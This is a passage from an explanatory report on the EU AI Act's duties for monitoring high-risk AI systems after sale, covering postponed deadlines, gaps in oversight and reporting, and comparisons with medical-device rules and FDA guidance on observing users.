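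These duties begin later than the EU first planned. A law that came into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The chapter containing the article on monitoring has formally applied since August 2026, but the article can have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, those bodies have since published one standard, on quality management.

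Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A council in the EU that buys a tool in 2026 might therefore wait almost four years for the rules' full protection.

| Duty | Who has it | Must anyone watch or consult users? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Provider | No, any relevant data will do |
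| Oversee the system in use (Article 26) | Deployer | No, although someone competent must be in charge |
| Tell staff before using it at work (Article 26) | Employer | It must inform them and their representatives, but the Act itself doesn't make it consult them |
| Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights (Article 27) | Mainly public bodies and those providing public services | No, although the Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected |
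| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | No |

A company could meet all these duties without visiting a user. It could collect error logs from customers that had each named a trained person to oversee the tool, and still not know that this person approves notes in two minutes. The duty to report has a similar gap, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the provider learns of the incident. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, which could include field observation, but it doesn't require them to do so.

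These duties might not apply to a transcription tool. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can declare a system not to be high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data. A vendor could argue that a transcription tool does only this. The argument is weaker for a tool that writes an assessment in its own words, and the vendor can't rely only on a social worker checking the result. *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that a human check does not by itself affect the classification.

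Anyone, including a parent or a research team, can complain to the authorities about a breach. If a product's maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT, the complaint will mostly go to the EU's AI Office, which can enter a company's premises and question its staff. But ordinary chatbot conversations are not usually a high-risk use, so the duties to monitor and report would seldom apply to harms in private chats.

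### What medical device regulators ask

Manufacturers of medical devices already have duties like these. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to collect and analyse data for as long as a device is in use, including feedback and complaints from users, and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties now apply to AI systems that count as medical devices, but they do not require manufacturers to observe people using the device.

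The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for observation. Its 2016 guidance on human factors covers medical devices that could cause serious harm if used incorrectly. It recommends that manufacturers test the final design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each user group, watching what they do as well as asking them about it. For earlier stages, it suggests contextual inquiry with people who use similar devices. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach to make its case.

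A test with fifteen people is enough to find common mistakes. A mistake that one person in five makes has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one that a person in a hundred makes has only a 14 percent chance. The test also takes place before the device goes on sale, usually in a simulated setting, so it can't show how people use it after a year.

By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance, with a template, on the plans that providers write for monitoring high-risk systems. The Commission could use the template to ask each provider how often it has watched people use its system since the last update, and whether it has spoken to anyone affected by the output.
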